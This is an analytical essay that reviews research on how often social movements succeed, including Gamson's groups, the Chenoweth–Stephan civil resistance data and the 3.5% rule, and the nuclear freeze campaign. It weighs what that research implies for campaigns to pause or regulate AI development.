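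Gamson then looked for traits that went with success. Groups did better if they made a single demand rather than several, had a central leadership and formal rules, or offered members some benefit for taking part. The 43% of groups that formally split did worse. Groups that used violence or other disruptive tactics won more often, while groups that suffered violence won less often. Gamson suspected that groups turned to violence because they were confident that they were already winning. If so, other groups could not expect the same success from copying the violence.

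Most of these comparisons looked at one trait at a time. A group that asks for one small thing may also find it easier to stay united, so a table of unity against success can't show whether the unity or the small demand mattered. Gamson printed his whole dataset in the book, so other sociologists could check the comparisons. *The outcomes of social movements* (Giugni, 1994) describes what they found.

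Steedly and Foley (1979) used statistical methods that weigh several traits together. They found that the best predictor of success was not wanting to remove an opponent from power. After that came the number of allies, the absence of splits, limited and specific goals, and a willingness to use sanctions. Mirowsky and Ross (1981) also backed most of Gamson's findings, with one exception. According to the textbook chapter, they found that central leadership and formal rules helped groups win acceptance but not new advantages. The chapter explains that officials and employers like to have an identifiable leader to talk to. An AI group with a director and formal rules might likewise get plenty of meetings without getting any regulation.

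Jack Goldstone (1980) disagreed with nearly all of this. In his re-analysis, national crises affected whether and when a group won, but its organisation and tactics did not. Frey and colleagues (1992) then analysed three versions of the sample: Gamson's original, one with Goldstone's corrections and one with their own. They found that groups did better if they avoided splits and did not try to displace their opponents.

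The findings on goals and unity have therefore held up best. Their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because these researchers all used much the same 53 groups, and a quirk of the sample would show up in every re-analysis. The groups may also not be independent cases, since one union's victory could depend on another's.

Studies in other settings have not consistently supported the finding about violence. Giugni (1998), in *Was It Worth the Effort?*, compares it with studies of strikes. In Italy between 1878 and 1903, violent strikes succeeded less often than peaceful ones, while in France violence was associated with success. Giugni thinks the contradiction may be only apparent, because a tactic that works in one political setting can fail in another.

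### Ninety-eight lobbying issues

Frank Baumgartner and four other political scientists counted issues instead of groups. For *Lobbying and Policy Change* (2009), they took a random sample of registered lobbying in Washington and asked the lobbyists what they had worked on most recently. This produced 98 issues, many of them too dull for newspapers to cover. The researchers interviewed more than 300 lobbyists and officials and followed the issues for several years.

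On roughly three in five issues, policy did not change. When it did change, it usually changed a lot. Defenders of the existing policy had a large advantage because they only had to block a bill at one of the many points where it could fail. Having more money than the other side helped surprisingly little, perhaps because rich and poor interests often lobbied on the same side.

The remaining two in five do not amount to a 40% success rate for people who want change, because a new law can be a compromise or go against the people who first raised the issue. Some stalled issues may also have moved after the researchers stopped watching. Every issue in the sample had at least one paid lobbyist, so the study missed causes that nobody had the money to bring to Washington.

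### Twenty communities at risk

Gamson and Baumgartner both studied people who had already organised. The sociologists Doug McAdam and Hilary Boudet instead started with communities that had a reason to organise, whether or not they did. Between 2006 and 2011 they compared 20 American communities where developers had proposed a major energy project. Federal officials had judged each project risky enough to the environment to need a formal review. McAdam and Boudet considered these communities "at risk" of mobilising and counted how many produced an opposition movement.

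One of the 20 communities produced a movement, and McAdam, in *What Do We Know About Movement Emergence and Success?*, calls even that one short-lived and very tame. The communities held 28 protests in total, 24 of them in the same place, and nobody was arrested or hurt. In almost a third of the communities, people came to welcome the project as a source of jobs.

McAdam was writing for people who hoped to start grassroots action against vaccine hesitancy, and he told them he had no formula for doing so. He blames his fellow sociologists for making movements look common. They have mostly studied large movements one at a time, which is selecting on the outcome, and behind nearly every one they find either a threat, such as a new incinerator, or a political opening, such as a split among the movement's opponents. But the 19 quiet communities faced a threat too. McAdam therefore wants researchers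 to compare attempts to mobilise or, better, communities with something to mobilise about.

An experiment from 1982 had already shown how often people do nothing about an obvious wrong. William Gamson and two colleagues recruited 33 groups of people for a paid discussion of community standards. The organiser, supposedly working for an oil company, pressed them harder and harder to make statements that would help the company take away a man's petrol station. By the end everyone could see what was happening, yet slightly fewer than half of the groups resisted.

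McAdam concludes that a threat matters only once people collectively see it as one, and that they usually need an existing organisation to act through. The civil rights movement had Black churches, though even there the leaders had to persuade cautious congregations that a boycott was part of their Christian duty. The 20 communities are a discouraging precedent for AI advocates who expect a frightening incident to create a movement by itself, because the threat those communities faced was local, officially certified and laid out in a site plan.

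McAdam and Boudet also looked at what became of the projects, but a cancelled project is poor evidence that protest works. Several of the 20 were terminals for importing liquefied natural gas. Companies across the United States dropped most of their plans for such terminals after shale drilling made domestic gas cheap, whether or not anyone had protested. Towns that had protested would naturally have credited their protests for the cancellations.

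### What the published studies add up to

Success looks much more common in the academic literature. *The Political Consequences of Social Movements* (Amenta, Caren and colleagues, 2010) reviewed the 45 articles on movements' political effects published between 2001 and 2009 in four leading sociology journals and the specialist journal *Mobilization*. The articles covered 54 movements or organisations, and researchers found at least one positive effect for 50 of them, no effect for three and a negative effect for one. Amenta and colleagues rated 18 of the positive effects as strong, 20 as moderate and 12 as weak.

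A positive effect here means that some measure of the movement, such as its membership or the number of its protests, was associated with some political result, such as a vote. A movement can have a positive effect and still lose its campaign, so the 93% figure, and the 70% figure for reasonably strong effects, are not success rates.

The choice of movements also makes the success rate look higher. Of the 54 analyses, 31 were of American campaigns for labour, Black civil rights, women's rights, the environment or immigration restriction, which are among the movements that the *New York Times* covered most in the twentieth century. Civil rights and feminism alone supplied 22. For the three most covered movements (labour, Black civil rights and feminism), 3 of 24 analyses (12.5%) found a weak effect or none. For the others, 13 of 30 (43%) found a weak effect, none or a negative one, and even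 these movements were prominent enough for a journal article. Journals may also be less willing to publish studies that find no effect.

Amenta and colleagues are fairly cautious about their own numbers. They are confident that the largest movements have influenced some of the issues those movements cared about, but they do not think anyone has shown whether most movements matter, or how much they matter compared with parties, presidents and the economy.

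In 47 of the review's 50 positive cases, the effect depended on something outside the movement, such as a sympathetic party in power. Amenta and colleagues therefore reject the search for a tactic that always works. They also divide lawmaking into getting an issue onto the agenda, writing a bill, passing it and carrying it out. Protest has the most influence at the first stage.

A message that recruits supporters can even cause trouble later. The Townsend Plan, a 1930s movement, demanded pensions of $200 a month for older Americans and quickly gained almost a million members. Its leaders recruited well but were so weak in Washington that they could not present coherent testimony to Congress. The bill they sponsored asked for much less, but opponents used the $200 figure to turn the public against the bill.

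### Who deserves the credit?

A movement that gets what it wanted may not have caused it. Giugni gives the example of Shell's 1995 plan to dispose of the Brent Spar, a disused North Sea oil installation. Greenpeace called for a boycott, drivers avoided Shell's petrol stations, especially in Germany, and the company gave up its plan within weeks. Although the demand was specific and the pressure was visible, Giugni points out that nobody can rule out in advance that a third party, perhaps a politician, changed the company's mind.

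Larger changes are harder to attribute to protest. In January 1989 a commemorative march in Leipzig drew at most 200 people, and by the autumn weekly marches there were drawing between 110,000 and 450,000. The East German government fell. But the marches grew while Mikhail Gorbachev was reforming the Soviet Union and the communist alliance was weakening, and Giugni doubts that they would have been as large or mattered as much otherwise.

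Statistical tests can sometimes show that a movement has been credited with a change it didn't cause. Suh (2012), in *Intricacies of Social Movement Outcome Research and Beyond*, cites a study of the American women's movement from 1956 to 1979, in which Soule and colleagues found that the movement's apparent effect on legislators' support for women's issues was spurious. More women were taking paid jobs, which had both strengthened the movement and improved women's position.

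Groups sometimes gain benefits they barely campaigned for. Amenta and colleagues report that Asian Americans, Latinos and American Indians benefited from federal affirmative action rules that their organisations had done little to win. White ethnic groups campaigned for the same benefits and failed because of how officials saw them. A historian who started with the groups that gained and looked for their campaigns would have trouble explaining these results.

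Movements can also get too little credit, since politicians dislike admitting that protesters influenced them. The textbook chapter describes a researcher who interviewed former officials about the Vietnam War. He asked what about the antiwar movement had caught their attention, rather than asking directly whether the protests had affected their decisions.

Several of these problems get worse when outcomes are measured over a longer period. Over ten years, more events besides the campaign could have caused the outcome, but a judgment made after one year may not hold. National prohibition of alcohol would have counted as a complete success in 1925 and as a failure in 1934, after its repeal.

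### Why the rates differ

The one-in-twenty figure from McAdam and Boudet's energy study is how often people with a grievance start a movement, while Gamson's 49% is how often groups that had already started got what they asked for. The two rates can't be multiplied to show that about one grievance in forty ends in victory, because they come from different populations, such as towns facing gas terminals in 2007 and trade unions in 1880.

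The same movement can count as a failure or a success, depending on the definition. The Townsend Plan never got its $200 pensions, so by a strict test it failed. But it influenced the Social Security Act of 1935, which gave older Americans a federal pension. Amenta and colleagues prefer to ask whether a movement brought benefits to the people it spoke for, and by that test the Townsend Plan did rather well.

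Kolb's *Protest and Opportunities* describes two studies of whether civil rights protest helped bring about equal employment laws. Burstein found no influence, while Santoro found a strong one. Both could be right, because Burstein counted the bills' sponsors in Congress and Santoro scored how much the bills covered.

Of these studies, Kolb's own work on opposition to nuclear power comes closest to examining a campaign against a technology. He compared 18 industrial democracies, chosen to include weak and unsuccessful movements as well as strong ones. For the years before the Chernobyl accident in 1986, he measured the share of planned nuclear capacity that each country had failed to build. This measure allows for partial victories, unlike a simple count of wins and losses.

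Earlier comparisons had mostly covered four or fewer countries, nearly always some mix of France, Germany, Sweden and the United States, where the protests were largest. They included too few weak movements to properly test whether a movement's strength mattered. They had also left out Denmark, Ireland and Luxembourg, where opponents stopped nuclear power before anyone had built a plant.

### Why no rate fits a halt to AI

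AI safety advocates have no success rate they can apply directly to their own campaign, especially if they want development to stop. Many of Gamson's groups were unions seeking recognition and better wages from an employer, who could agree and stay in business. In the re-analyses, groups that wanted to displace their opponent did worst. A halt to AI development may not count as displacement in Gamson's sense, because it would leave the managers of AI companies in their jobs, but the difference is small for a company that does little except develop advanced models.

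Amenta and colleagues say the policies that movements find hardest to influence include military matters, policies with a great deal of money or power at stake, and questions on which public opinion is already very strong. AI development fits at least the first two, since governments want advanced AI for their armed forces and investors have put enormous sums into it. One study in their review found that antiwar movements had no influence on military spending, which is a worrying precedent for a campaign that asks governments to give up a possible military advantage.

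A lasting halt would also need several governments to act together. Gamson and Baumgartner studied only the United States, and Kolb deliberately limited his theory to politics within a country. The samples also provide little evidence about how quickly campaigns succeed. Baumgartner's team saw no change on most issues over several years, which is about as long as some AI advocates think they have.

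The evidence fits other demands better. Campaigners who want to stop a new bill from weakening existing AI rules are defending the status quo, so they would have the advantage that Baumgartner's team found. A campaign for reporting requirements is close to an ordinary lobbying issue, so the 98 issues are a reasonable place to start. Opposition to a local data centre resembles the cases in the energy study, and an estimate of its success rate should start with every site that developers have proposed, including those where no protest group formed.

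For the most ambitious demands, Goldstone's result could matter more than any average success rate. If campaigns win mainly during national crises, a rate averaged over all years will be too high for quiet years and too low for turbulent ones. Campaigners for a halt would then need to know how likely a crisis is, which they can't learn from counting past campaigns.

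## Did missing failures distort the best-known finding about protest?

The most widely quoted success rates for protest come from a study that counted failures as well as wins. In *Why Civil Resistance Works* (2011), the political scientists Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan compared 323 campaigns from 1900 to 2006. Nonviolent campaigns succeeded 53% of the time and violent ones 26%, according to figures Common Dreams (2008) quoted from their earlier article. Activists in many countries, including at least one AI protest group, have since relied on the result.

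A study that includes failures can still be biased if it misses more of them on one side of the comparison. Failed peaceful campaigns are probably the hardest to find, and if many are missing, the 53% success rate for peaceful campaigns is too high.

### What Chenoweth and Stephan counted

Nearly all the campaigns aimed to overthrow a government, end a foreign occupation or break away from a state, goals that researchers call "maximalist". The nonviolent campaigns include India's independence movement and the protests that removed Ferdinand Marcos in the Philippines in 1986. Stephan and Chenoweth defined a campaign as a series of organised, lasting and observable events directed at a particular target, so a single march did not qualify.

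To count as a success, a campaign had to achieve its stated goal within a year or two and have a discernible effect on the outcome. Campaigns that won only significant concessions fell into a separate category, limited success (Matthews 2020, *Social movements and the (mis)use of research*).

Chenoweth and Stephan argue that peaceful protest works better mainly because more people can join it. Large and varied crowds are more likely to include friends and relatives of soldiers and officials, who may then stop obeying the government. In a talk published as *How AI Can Support Democracy Movements* (2025), Chenoweth gives the example of Serbia in 2000, where police pretended not to hear an order to fire on protesters. Activists heard the order on stolen walkie-talkies and realised they had won when nobody fired.

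### Which failures go unrecorded

In *Civil resistance in the streetlight* (2023), the political scientist Christoph Dworschak argues that violence makes resistance campaigns more visible to researchers. The title refers to the streetlight effect, the tendency to search where looking is easiest. A campaign that topples a government enters the history books whether it was violent or peaceful. A failed insurgency leaves casualties, which foreign reporters and military historians count, but a failed peaceful campaign can end with a few arrests and no foreign coverage.

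Chenoweth and Stephan could also draw on systematic databases of wars and insurgencies for violent campaigns, but for nonviolent ones they had to rely mainly on three works that were not meant to be complete. One was about transitions from autocracy to democracy, so it mostly covered campaigns that had won. Another used only English-language material available in British libraries.

They knew their list might be missing failed nonviolent campaigns, so they checked it against encyclopedias and case studies and consulted about a dozen experts on nonviolent conflict. They also tested an extreme scenario in which half of the violent campaigns were really failed nonviolent ones, and violent campaigns were still no more successful.

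A simple calculation gives much the same answer. Chenoweth and Schock (2015) count 106 primarily nonviolent campaigns in the data. A 53% success rate means that about 56 of them succeeded. Lowering that rate to 26% would take about 110 missing failures, more than all the nonviolent campaigns in the data.

In *Does Nonviolence Work?*, Lehoucq (2015) concluded that civil disobedience fails as often as violence in toppling authoritarian regimes. He found 13 South American campaigns that he thought met the list's criteria but were not on it. Eleven were nonviolent, and only three of those succeeded. Chenoweth acknowledged that the list had missed some cases but replied that Lehoucq may have applied different criteria.

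Adding Lehoucq's eleven campaigns would lower the nonviolent success rate only from 53% to about 50%. But eight of the eleven failed, which is a lot compared with the roughly 49 nonviolent failures on the whole list. All eleven come from one continent, and nobody has searched every other region as closely.

### One more failure

The raw success rates don't show whether nonviolence itself caused the difference, because peaceful campaigns may arise more often in countries where the government is already weak. So Chenoweth and Stephan also ran eight regression models, which estimate the effect of nonviolence while holding other factors constant.

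Dworschak reproduced the book's estimates but disagreed about how strong they were. In three of the eight models, the effect of nonviolence was not statistically significant on its own. The book marked it as significant because, as a footnote explained, nonviolence and the number of participants were significant when tested together.

He then tested the fullest model in which nonviolence was significant by itself. It takes account of how democratic the government was, the country's population and power, violent repression, and the campaign's goals and size. Only 134 of the 323 campaigns had all this information:

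| | Succeeded | Failed | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nonviolent | 29 | 21 | 58% |
| Violent | 23 | 61 | 27% |

To see how much missing failures would matter, Dworschak added invented ones based on 28 real nonviolent failures that were left out of the model because some of their data were missing. He filled the gaps with plausible values in 50 different ways, producing 1,400 possible campaigns. He then added between one and five of these to the 134, ran the model again, and repeated this 10,000 times for each number.

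Adding one failed campaign to the data usually made the effect of nonviolence statistically insignificant, because the effect was only just significant to begin with. If nonviolence made no difference, a result at least this strong would occur by chance about 7% of the time. That meets a 10% threshold for significance, but not the 5% threshold many researchers use. One more failure was usually enough to push the figure past 10%, but a single campaign among 135 hardly changes the estimated size of the effect.

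In another test, Dworschak drew thousands of new samples at random from the same 134 campaigns, so that some campaigns appeared several times and others not at all. Nonviolence had a positive effect in 93% of the samples, but the effect was significant at the 10% level in only 28%. He then made nonviolent failures more likely to be drawn, to make up for any that the original list had missed. When they were twice as likely to be drawn as other campaigns, the average effect fell to about zero. This amounts to assuming that the original list had missed about half of all nonviolent failures. Dworschak calls this scenario fairly extreme, but it is more plausible if Lehoucq's results for South America are typical.

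The result also depends on whether the model includes a campaign's size. If nonviolence works by attracting more people, a model that holds size constant removes much of the effect it is meant to measure. Without size, the effect was much larger, and it usually stayed significant after Dworschak added up to 17 failures. In a fuller model that also accounts for continent and decade, it stayed significant with up to seven.

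But leaving size out is also a problem, because a campaign that already has mass support may find it easier both to stay peaceful and to win. Dworschak calculated that an unmeasured factor about as influential as the campaign's goals could make the larger effect, estimated without size, insignificant too. Size is probably both a result and a cause of nonviolence, so neither version of the model is clearly right.

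Dworschak criticizes only the book's statistical evidence, and he thanks Chenoweth for help with the paper. He does not claim that civil resistance fails or that violence works better. He says his results suggest at most that the two may be equally effective, which would still make nonviolence a viable alternative. He also points to case studies of successful civil resistance, and to better evidence that peaceful movements lead to more durable democracies.

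Missing failures probably inflated the nonviolent success rate, but nobody knows by how much. The raw gap between the success rates of nonviolent campaigns (53%) and violent ones (26%) would remain even if many failures were missing from the list. It is much less certain that nonviolence caused the gap, and that would be true even if the list were complete.

### The 3.5% rule

The study's most influential offshoot, the 3.5% rule, does not appear in the book. While preparing a workshop for activists, Chenoweth noticed that every campaign on the list that had mobilised at least 3.5% of the population had succeeded. Chenoweth presented this in a 2013 TEDx talk, building on work that the political scientist Mark Lichbach had published in 1995. Robson's *The '3.5% rule'* (2019), published by the BBC, reported that protests above the threshold had "never failed to bring about change". The campaigns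 on the list had sought new governments or independence, which is much narrower than "change".

Some summaries are even less accurate. The Center for American Progress, a think tank, refers to "more than 300 instances" of transformative change in which 3.5% of the population or less took part. It seems to have counted all 323 campaigns on the list as successes, though the published success rates imply that only about 112 succeeded.

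The rule refers to the number of people at a single peak event, such as the largest demonstration, according to Commons Library, an online collection for activists. That number is easy to confuse with the total who take part over months. Direct Action Everywhere, the animal rights group, has had to correct its own account of the figure. It notes that 15 to 26 million Americans joined the Black Lives Matter protests in the summer of 2020. That is well over 3.5% of the population (about 11 million people), but they did not all march on the same day.

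Missing cases are less of a problem for the 3.5% rule than for the overall success rates, because a protest by one person in thirty is hard to overlook. But the rule's sample is small. In *Questions, Answers, and Some Cautionary Updates Regarding the 3.5% Rule* (2020), Chenoweth notes that most successful mass nonviolent movements never reached the threshold. The original list had about 56 nonviolent successes, so the rule is probably based on fewer than 28 campaigns. If the true failure rate for campaigns of this size were one in ten, 28 successes in a row would still happen about 5% of the time.

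The 3.5% rule also has known exceptions. Chenoweth reports that the uprising in Bahrain from 2011 to 2014 failed decisively, although more than 6% of the population took part at its peak. Wikipedia also lists Brunei, and cites Chenoweth's explanation that both countries were small monarchies whose rulers had powerful foreign allies. The New European's *The 3.5% rule needs protesting* suggests Hong Kong, where organisers said that two million of the city's roughly seven million people joined a march in 2019. Even the police estimate of about 338,000 is over 4% of the population. Hong Kong is a less clear-cut failure than Bahrain, because the government withdrew the extradition bill that had set off the protests. But the protesters did not get the democratic elections they also wanted, and Beijing imposed a harsh security law the next year.

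For strategists, the direction of cause and effect matters more than the exceptions. Politics Outdoors' *The 3.5% fallacy* (2025) asks under what circumstances so many people could protest peacefully. Crowds may grow because a government is already losing control, in which case their size is partly a sign of coming victory. Rupert Read, a spokesperson for the climate group Extinction Rebellion, made the related point in 2019 that the campaigns that passed 3.5% were trying to win over the broad population of their country, not to reach that threshold, and that the large crowds were a side effect.

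Chenoweth says nobody knows whether the rule will hold once campaigners deliberately aim for 3.5% of the population, especially if they skip the organising and training that earlier movements needed to draw such crowds. Social media makes those steps easier to skip, and PBS (2023) notes that mobilising 3.5% of a population takes much less effort now than it did 50 or 100 years ago. A crowd of that size may therefore show less commitment today than it did in 1986.

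### Extinction Rebellion and Stop AI

Extinction Rebellion launched in Britain in late 2018 and became the best-known user of the rule. Its American website said research had shown "conclusively" that governments give in or collapse once 3.5% of the population joins sustained resistance. Notes for its public talks gave a figure of 1% to 3%, and one of its founders said 1% to 3.4%, but no version of the rule supports these lower numbers.

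Matthews, who belongs to Extinction Rebellion, objects mainly to the kind of campaign the group compared itself with. The data contain no nonviolent campaigns from the United States, Britain, France, Italy, Australia or New Zealand. They include no strikes for better pay and no campaigns to get a parliament to pass an environmental law. Chenoweth said in a 2016 radio interview that nobody yet knew whether the success rates applied to such goals. Roger Hallam, another of the group's founders, said that mass civil resistance was happening in a Western democracy "for the first time", yet he called people who doubted it would succeed "social scientifically illiterate".

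A democracy has more ways to deal with a large protest than a dictatorship does. Matthews argues that dictators often respond with force, which can expose how weak their support is. An elected government can accept a few demands, offer the leaders a seat on a committee, or wait for the next election. Extinction Rebellion's protests drew large crowds and much attention, but Harris (2021), in *Social Movement Case Studies Methodology*, judged that after three years the group had arguably achieved one of its three goals. One possible reason, he suggests, is that the group took as precedents the American civil rights movement and Indian independence, which were led by the people who stood to benefit. Environmentalism is a movement of allies, who speak largely on behalf of others.

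In September 2019 about 170,000 people in New Zealand, almost exactly 3.5% of the population, joined a climate strike. Greenpeace's New Zealand branch said this was "enough to change our world". Parliament passed a climate law within six weeks, but the government had introduced the bill in May, so the strike can't have been the reason the bill existed.

A tactic can spread widely without evidence that it works. Matthews cites a 1999 study by the sociologist Sarah Soule of American students in the 1980s who wanted their colleges to sell their investments in South Africa. Students built replica shantytowns on campus, and the tactic spread quickly because it got into the news and resembled the familiar sit-in. But colleges with shantytowns sold their investments more slowly than colleges without them. Students elsewhere could see the publicity much more easily than they could see whether the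 colleges sold their investments.

Among AI protest groups, Stop AI cites the rule explicitly. UnHerd compares the group's methods with those of Extinction Rebellion and Just Stop Oil, and Stop AI's published proposal has the same theory of success. The proposal cites a study showing that active peaceful protest by 3.5% of a population has a very high success rate at overthrowing tyrannical governments, then sets out a plan to "hit that 3.5% population threshold" in the United States and so stop AI development.

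The governments on the list fell when soldiers, officials or other supporters stopped obeying them. A government that banned advanced AI would stay in power and need its officials to obey so that they could enforce the ban. A campaign for a ban has to persuade or pressure the government into acting, and the data contain almost no campaigns of that kind. Stop AI addresses the difference between a dictatorship and a democracy by calling the American government tyrannical because it refuses to protect people from AI, but this does not make the evidence fit. The group does say that it uses the statistic only to show the power of peaceful protest, and that civil disobedience may not work.

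The proposal also mentions Just Stop Oil, which demanded an end to new British oil and gas licences. Stop AI says the group won this with far less than 1% of the population, which suggests that 3.5% is the wrong target. The Labour government that adopted the policy had promised it before the 2024 election, and it is hard to say how much the protests contributed to that promise. Stop AI does not mention Insulate Britain, which blocked roads but did not win its demand.

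### Success rates are falling

The 53% is also an average over a century in which the success rate changed a lot. Matthews reports that Chenoweth and Stephan found nonviolent campaigns succeeded about 40% of the time in the 1940s and 70% in the early 2000s. Their book came out in 2011, after this long rise. In the 2025 talk, Chenoweth said success rates had since fallen, especially over the last ten years. Armed movements are also winning less often than at any time in the past 125 years. Reform movements, such as those for better wages or environmental protection, are being defeated more often, though the share that win outright has stayed roughly flat.

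Chenoweth thinks authoritarian governments have learned from the movements that beat them and from one another. They now train police and soldiers to see protesters as agents of foreign enemies, pay off the people closest to the ruler, and jail selected leaders instead of shooting into crowds. Myanmar's military rulers shut down the internet to stop people organising, then restored it when they wanted news of an execution to spread.

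A student paper by Holmberg, *The decline in success of nonviolent conflicts*, compared campaigns from 1945 to 1999 with those from 2000 to 2013 and found that mobilisation had dropped. *Only a Moment in Time* (Dahl et al., 2026) found that the effect of mass protest on transitions to democracy varies between periods, so a success rate from one era may be a poor guide to the next.

Better records could explain part of the decline in peaceful campaigns' success rate. Dworschak notes that failed peaceful campaigns were more likely to go unrecorded before social media. A movement that police crushed in 1955, for example, may have left no trace abroad. If researchers now find more of the failures, the measured success rate would fall even if protest worked as well as ever. This can't be the whole explanation, because armed movements left better records all along and their success rate has fallen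 too. But if better records explain part of the decline, the earlier success rates were overstated.

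## Did the nuclear freeze movement fail?

A success rate depends on which campaigns count as successes, and historians have never settled whether the American nuclear freeze movement of the 1980s was one. The movement demanded that the United States and the Soviet Union stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons, and the two governments never signed an agreement to do so. But in 1987 they signed the INF Treaty, which abolished a whole class of missiles, and in 1991 they agreed to cut their long-range weapons.

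Some AI campaigners have adopted the nuclear freeze movement as their model. The Nation's *Freeze AI!*, published in September 2026, recommends it as a remarkable and overlooked example for anyone who wants to stop the race between AI companies. Irreplaceable chose "Freeze AI Now" as the slogan for its *National Walkout to Freeze AI* on 20 October 2026. Its partners include the Women's March, the Sunrise Movement and National Nurses United.

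### From a four-page proposal to Central Park

In 1979, several of the main American peace groups wanted the United States to stop building nuclear weapons even if the Soviet Union did not. Randall Forsberg, a defence researcher and doctoral student at MIT, told them that most Americans would support a halt if it bound both countries, according to the historian Wittner in *The Nuclear Freeze and Its Impact*. She published her "Call to Halt the Nuclear Arms Race" with three of these groups in April 1980. President Johnson had suggested a freeze in the 1960s, but Forsberg's version covered testing, production and deployment together. It also kept the rough balance between the superpowers, so opponents could not easily call it one-sided disarmament.

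Forsberg and a colleague drew up a plan for 1980 to 1984 in which the campaign would win over peace groups, then large interest groups, then the general public, before entering electoral politics. Supporters in western Massachusetts did not wait, and put a freeze question on the ballot in November 1980. Of the 62 towns that voted on it, 59 approved. In *A Force to be Reckoned With*, a paper based on White House files, Maar reports that the question passed in 30 of the 33 communities that Ronald Reagan carried in the presidential election that day.

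Reagan's first years in office helped the campaign grow. His officials talked about fighting and winning a nuclear war, and one said that everybody would survive if there were enough shovels to go around. In March 1982, 159 of 180 Vermont town meetings voted for a freeze. On 12 June, an estimated 750,000 to a million people marched to Central Park in New York, then the largest political demonstration in American history. Campaigners also delivered petitions with 2.3 million signatures to the American and Soviet missions to the United Nations.

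That year ten states, the District of Columbia and 37 cities and counties held referendums on the freeze. The freeze won in every state except Arizona and in all but three of the localities. In a 2025 article for the Kroc Institute, the peace scholar David Cortright counts more than 18 million votes, 60% of them in favour. The results did not bind the federal government.

Polls in 1983 found average support of 72% for a freeze, well above its share of the vote in referendums. In California, where Reagan and his officials campaigned against the measure, it passed by only 52% to 48%. The places that voted were not a random sample of the country, but the gap suggests that support weakened once opponents argued their case. The California campaign also spent about $2 million on advertisements, and one activist complained that this had done little to build local networks that could produce a hundred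 letters to a congressman at short notice.

### How the campaign stalled

Senators Edward Kennedy and Mark Hatfield announced a freeze resolution in March 1982, while the campaign was still trying to build support district by district. A Truthout article describes some politicians as a bit too eager because they took the proposal to Congress before the public had fully mobilised. Cortright (2022), in *Nuclear Anxieties, Then and Now*, notes that Forsberg had not meant her proposal as legislation. Once politicians had introduced their resolutions, the campaign had little choice but to go along.

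The House passed its freeze resolution in May 1983 by 278 votes to 149, after members had added amendments that muddled the wording. The resolution was non-binding and left the US and Soviet governments to decide when and how to stop the arms race. Within weeks Congress authorised money for the MX, a new missile with ten warheads. A member could therefore vote for a very popular idea without giving up any weapons. The Senate, where Republicans had a majority, rejected the resolution later that year.

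The Reagan administration attacked the campaign in public while borrowing from it. In November 1982 Reagan claimed that "foreign agents" had helped start it, though an FBI report released the next March found no evidence that the Soviet Union ran it. Maar quotes White House aide James Cicconi, who argued that officials would not co-opt much of the movement unless they adopted the "freeze language."

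Reagan also had arms-control plans of his own. Under the "zero option" of November 1981, NATO would cancel its new medium-range missiles in Europe if the Soviet Union scrapped its existing ones. History News Network reports that a State Department official, Richard Burt, told the activist Mary Kaldor with a chuckle that the idea came from the protesters' banners. Many observers thought the offer was designed to be refused. In March 1983, while the House was debating the freeze, Reagan announced the Strategic Defense Initiative, a planned shield against missiles. After these proposals, voters who feared nuclear war could believe that Reagan was also trying to prevent one.

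The Soviet Union hurt the campaign by shooting down a Korean airliner in September 1983, and press coverage of the freeze fell quickly after that year. All the major Democratic presidential candidates endorsed the freeze in 1984, and the party put it in its platform. But its nominee, Walter Mondale, failed to make arms control a defining issue, and Reagan, who was now promising negotiation, won 49 states. In 1987 the campaign merged with SANE, an older disarmament group, and the new organisation later became Peace Action.

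Cortright, who led SANE during these years, thinks accounts of the movement's collapse are overstated. SANE's membership kept growing after 1984. A parallel campaign helped cut the planned number of MX missiles from 200 to 50, and in 1992 Congress stopped paying for nuclear tests. Congress could grant both demands by withholding money, whereas a mutual freeze needed the president and Moscow to agree.

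### Who changed Reagan's course?

Officials rarely admit that protesters influenced them, so the sociologist Meyer, in *How to Save the World*, proposes tracking several measures of nuclear policy over time. For the freeze they point in different directions:

| Measure | What happened |
|---|---|
| The president's language | Reagan stopped talking about limited nuclear war and spoke of preventing one |
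| Arms control | Early talks failed, but the superpowers signed treaties in 1987 and 1991 |
| New weapons | NATO deployed its new missiles in Europe, while Congress cut the MX but did not cancel it |
| Military spending | It kept rising as the movement declined |
| Culture | About 100 million Americans watched *The Day After*, a 1983 television film about a nuclear attack |

The strongest case for the movement's influence is the change in Reagan's language. In April 1982, soon after the freeze resolution reached Congress, he began to say that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought". Cortright points out that Reagan softened his tone before Mikhail Gorbachev came to power in March 1985, so Soviet reform cannot explain it. The White House memos show a motive, and they are better evidence than memoirs because officials wrote them at the time for one another. But they mostly record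 a plan to defeat the freeze by using similar language, and it is harder to show that the movement changed what Reagan wanted.

Wittner bases this partly on a remark from the autumn of 1983, when Reagan told his secretary of state that if arms control remained an issue, perhaps he should propose to the Soviet leader that they eliminate all nuclear weapons. Public pressure was evidently on his mind. But in the same few months, the Soviet Union shot down the airliner, huge crowds marched in Europe, and Reagan watched *The Day After*, which he wrote left him "greatly depressed". Some historians, including Paul Lettow, think he had long wanted to abolish nuclear weapons. Maar objects that Reagan was more a performer than a maker of nuclear policy, and relied on advisers who detested arms control. If Lettow is right, the movement may still have made it easier for Reagan to act on a wish he already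 had.

The treaties are harder to credit to the movement because they came only after Gorbachev took office. Wittner argues that the movement had influenced Gorbachev too. Gorbachev met its leaders often, and in 1988 he said that his "new thinking" had absorbed the demands of antiwar organisations. If that is true, both Soviet change and Western protest could help explain the treaties. But Gorbachev made that remark to an American newspaper whose readers he wanted to win over, and he also needed to cut military costs to help a struggling economy. At a Wilson Center event, a historian and a retired American arms negotiator broadly agreed with Wittner's thesis but disagreed with him on important points.

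Supporters of the arms build-up, which the movement opposed, credit it with ending the Cold War. George Bush, quoted in a ZNetwork essay, said the Russians had been unable to keep up, and that the Cold War would still be going on if the country had listened to the "nuclear freezers".

The INF Treaty fits more than one of these explanations. NATO began deploying its missiles in late 1983 despite the protests, and the Soviet Union walked out of the talks. Four years later Gorbachev signed a treaty much like the zero option. Supporters of the build-up can argue that the deployment, which a freeze in early 1983 would have prevented, gave the United States missiles to trade. The movement's defenders can argue that Reagan had taken the zero option from the protesters, and that public opinion would have made it awkward to withdraw once Gorbachev accepted. We cannot know whether the treaty would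 have been signed without the protests or without the missiles.

Meyer puts more weight on political opportunity, the conditions that make people receptive to a movement's claims, than on anyone's strategy. In his account, mass movements against nuclear weapons appear when policy shifts sharply and experts who have lost the argument inside government turn to the public for help. Reagan's early hostility to arms control created these conditions. When he responded to the movement by returning to negotiation, its simple demand for restraint seemed less urgent and its broad coalition became harder to hold together.

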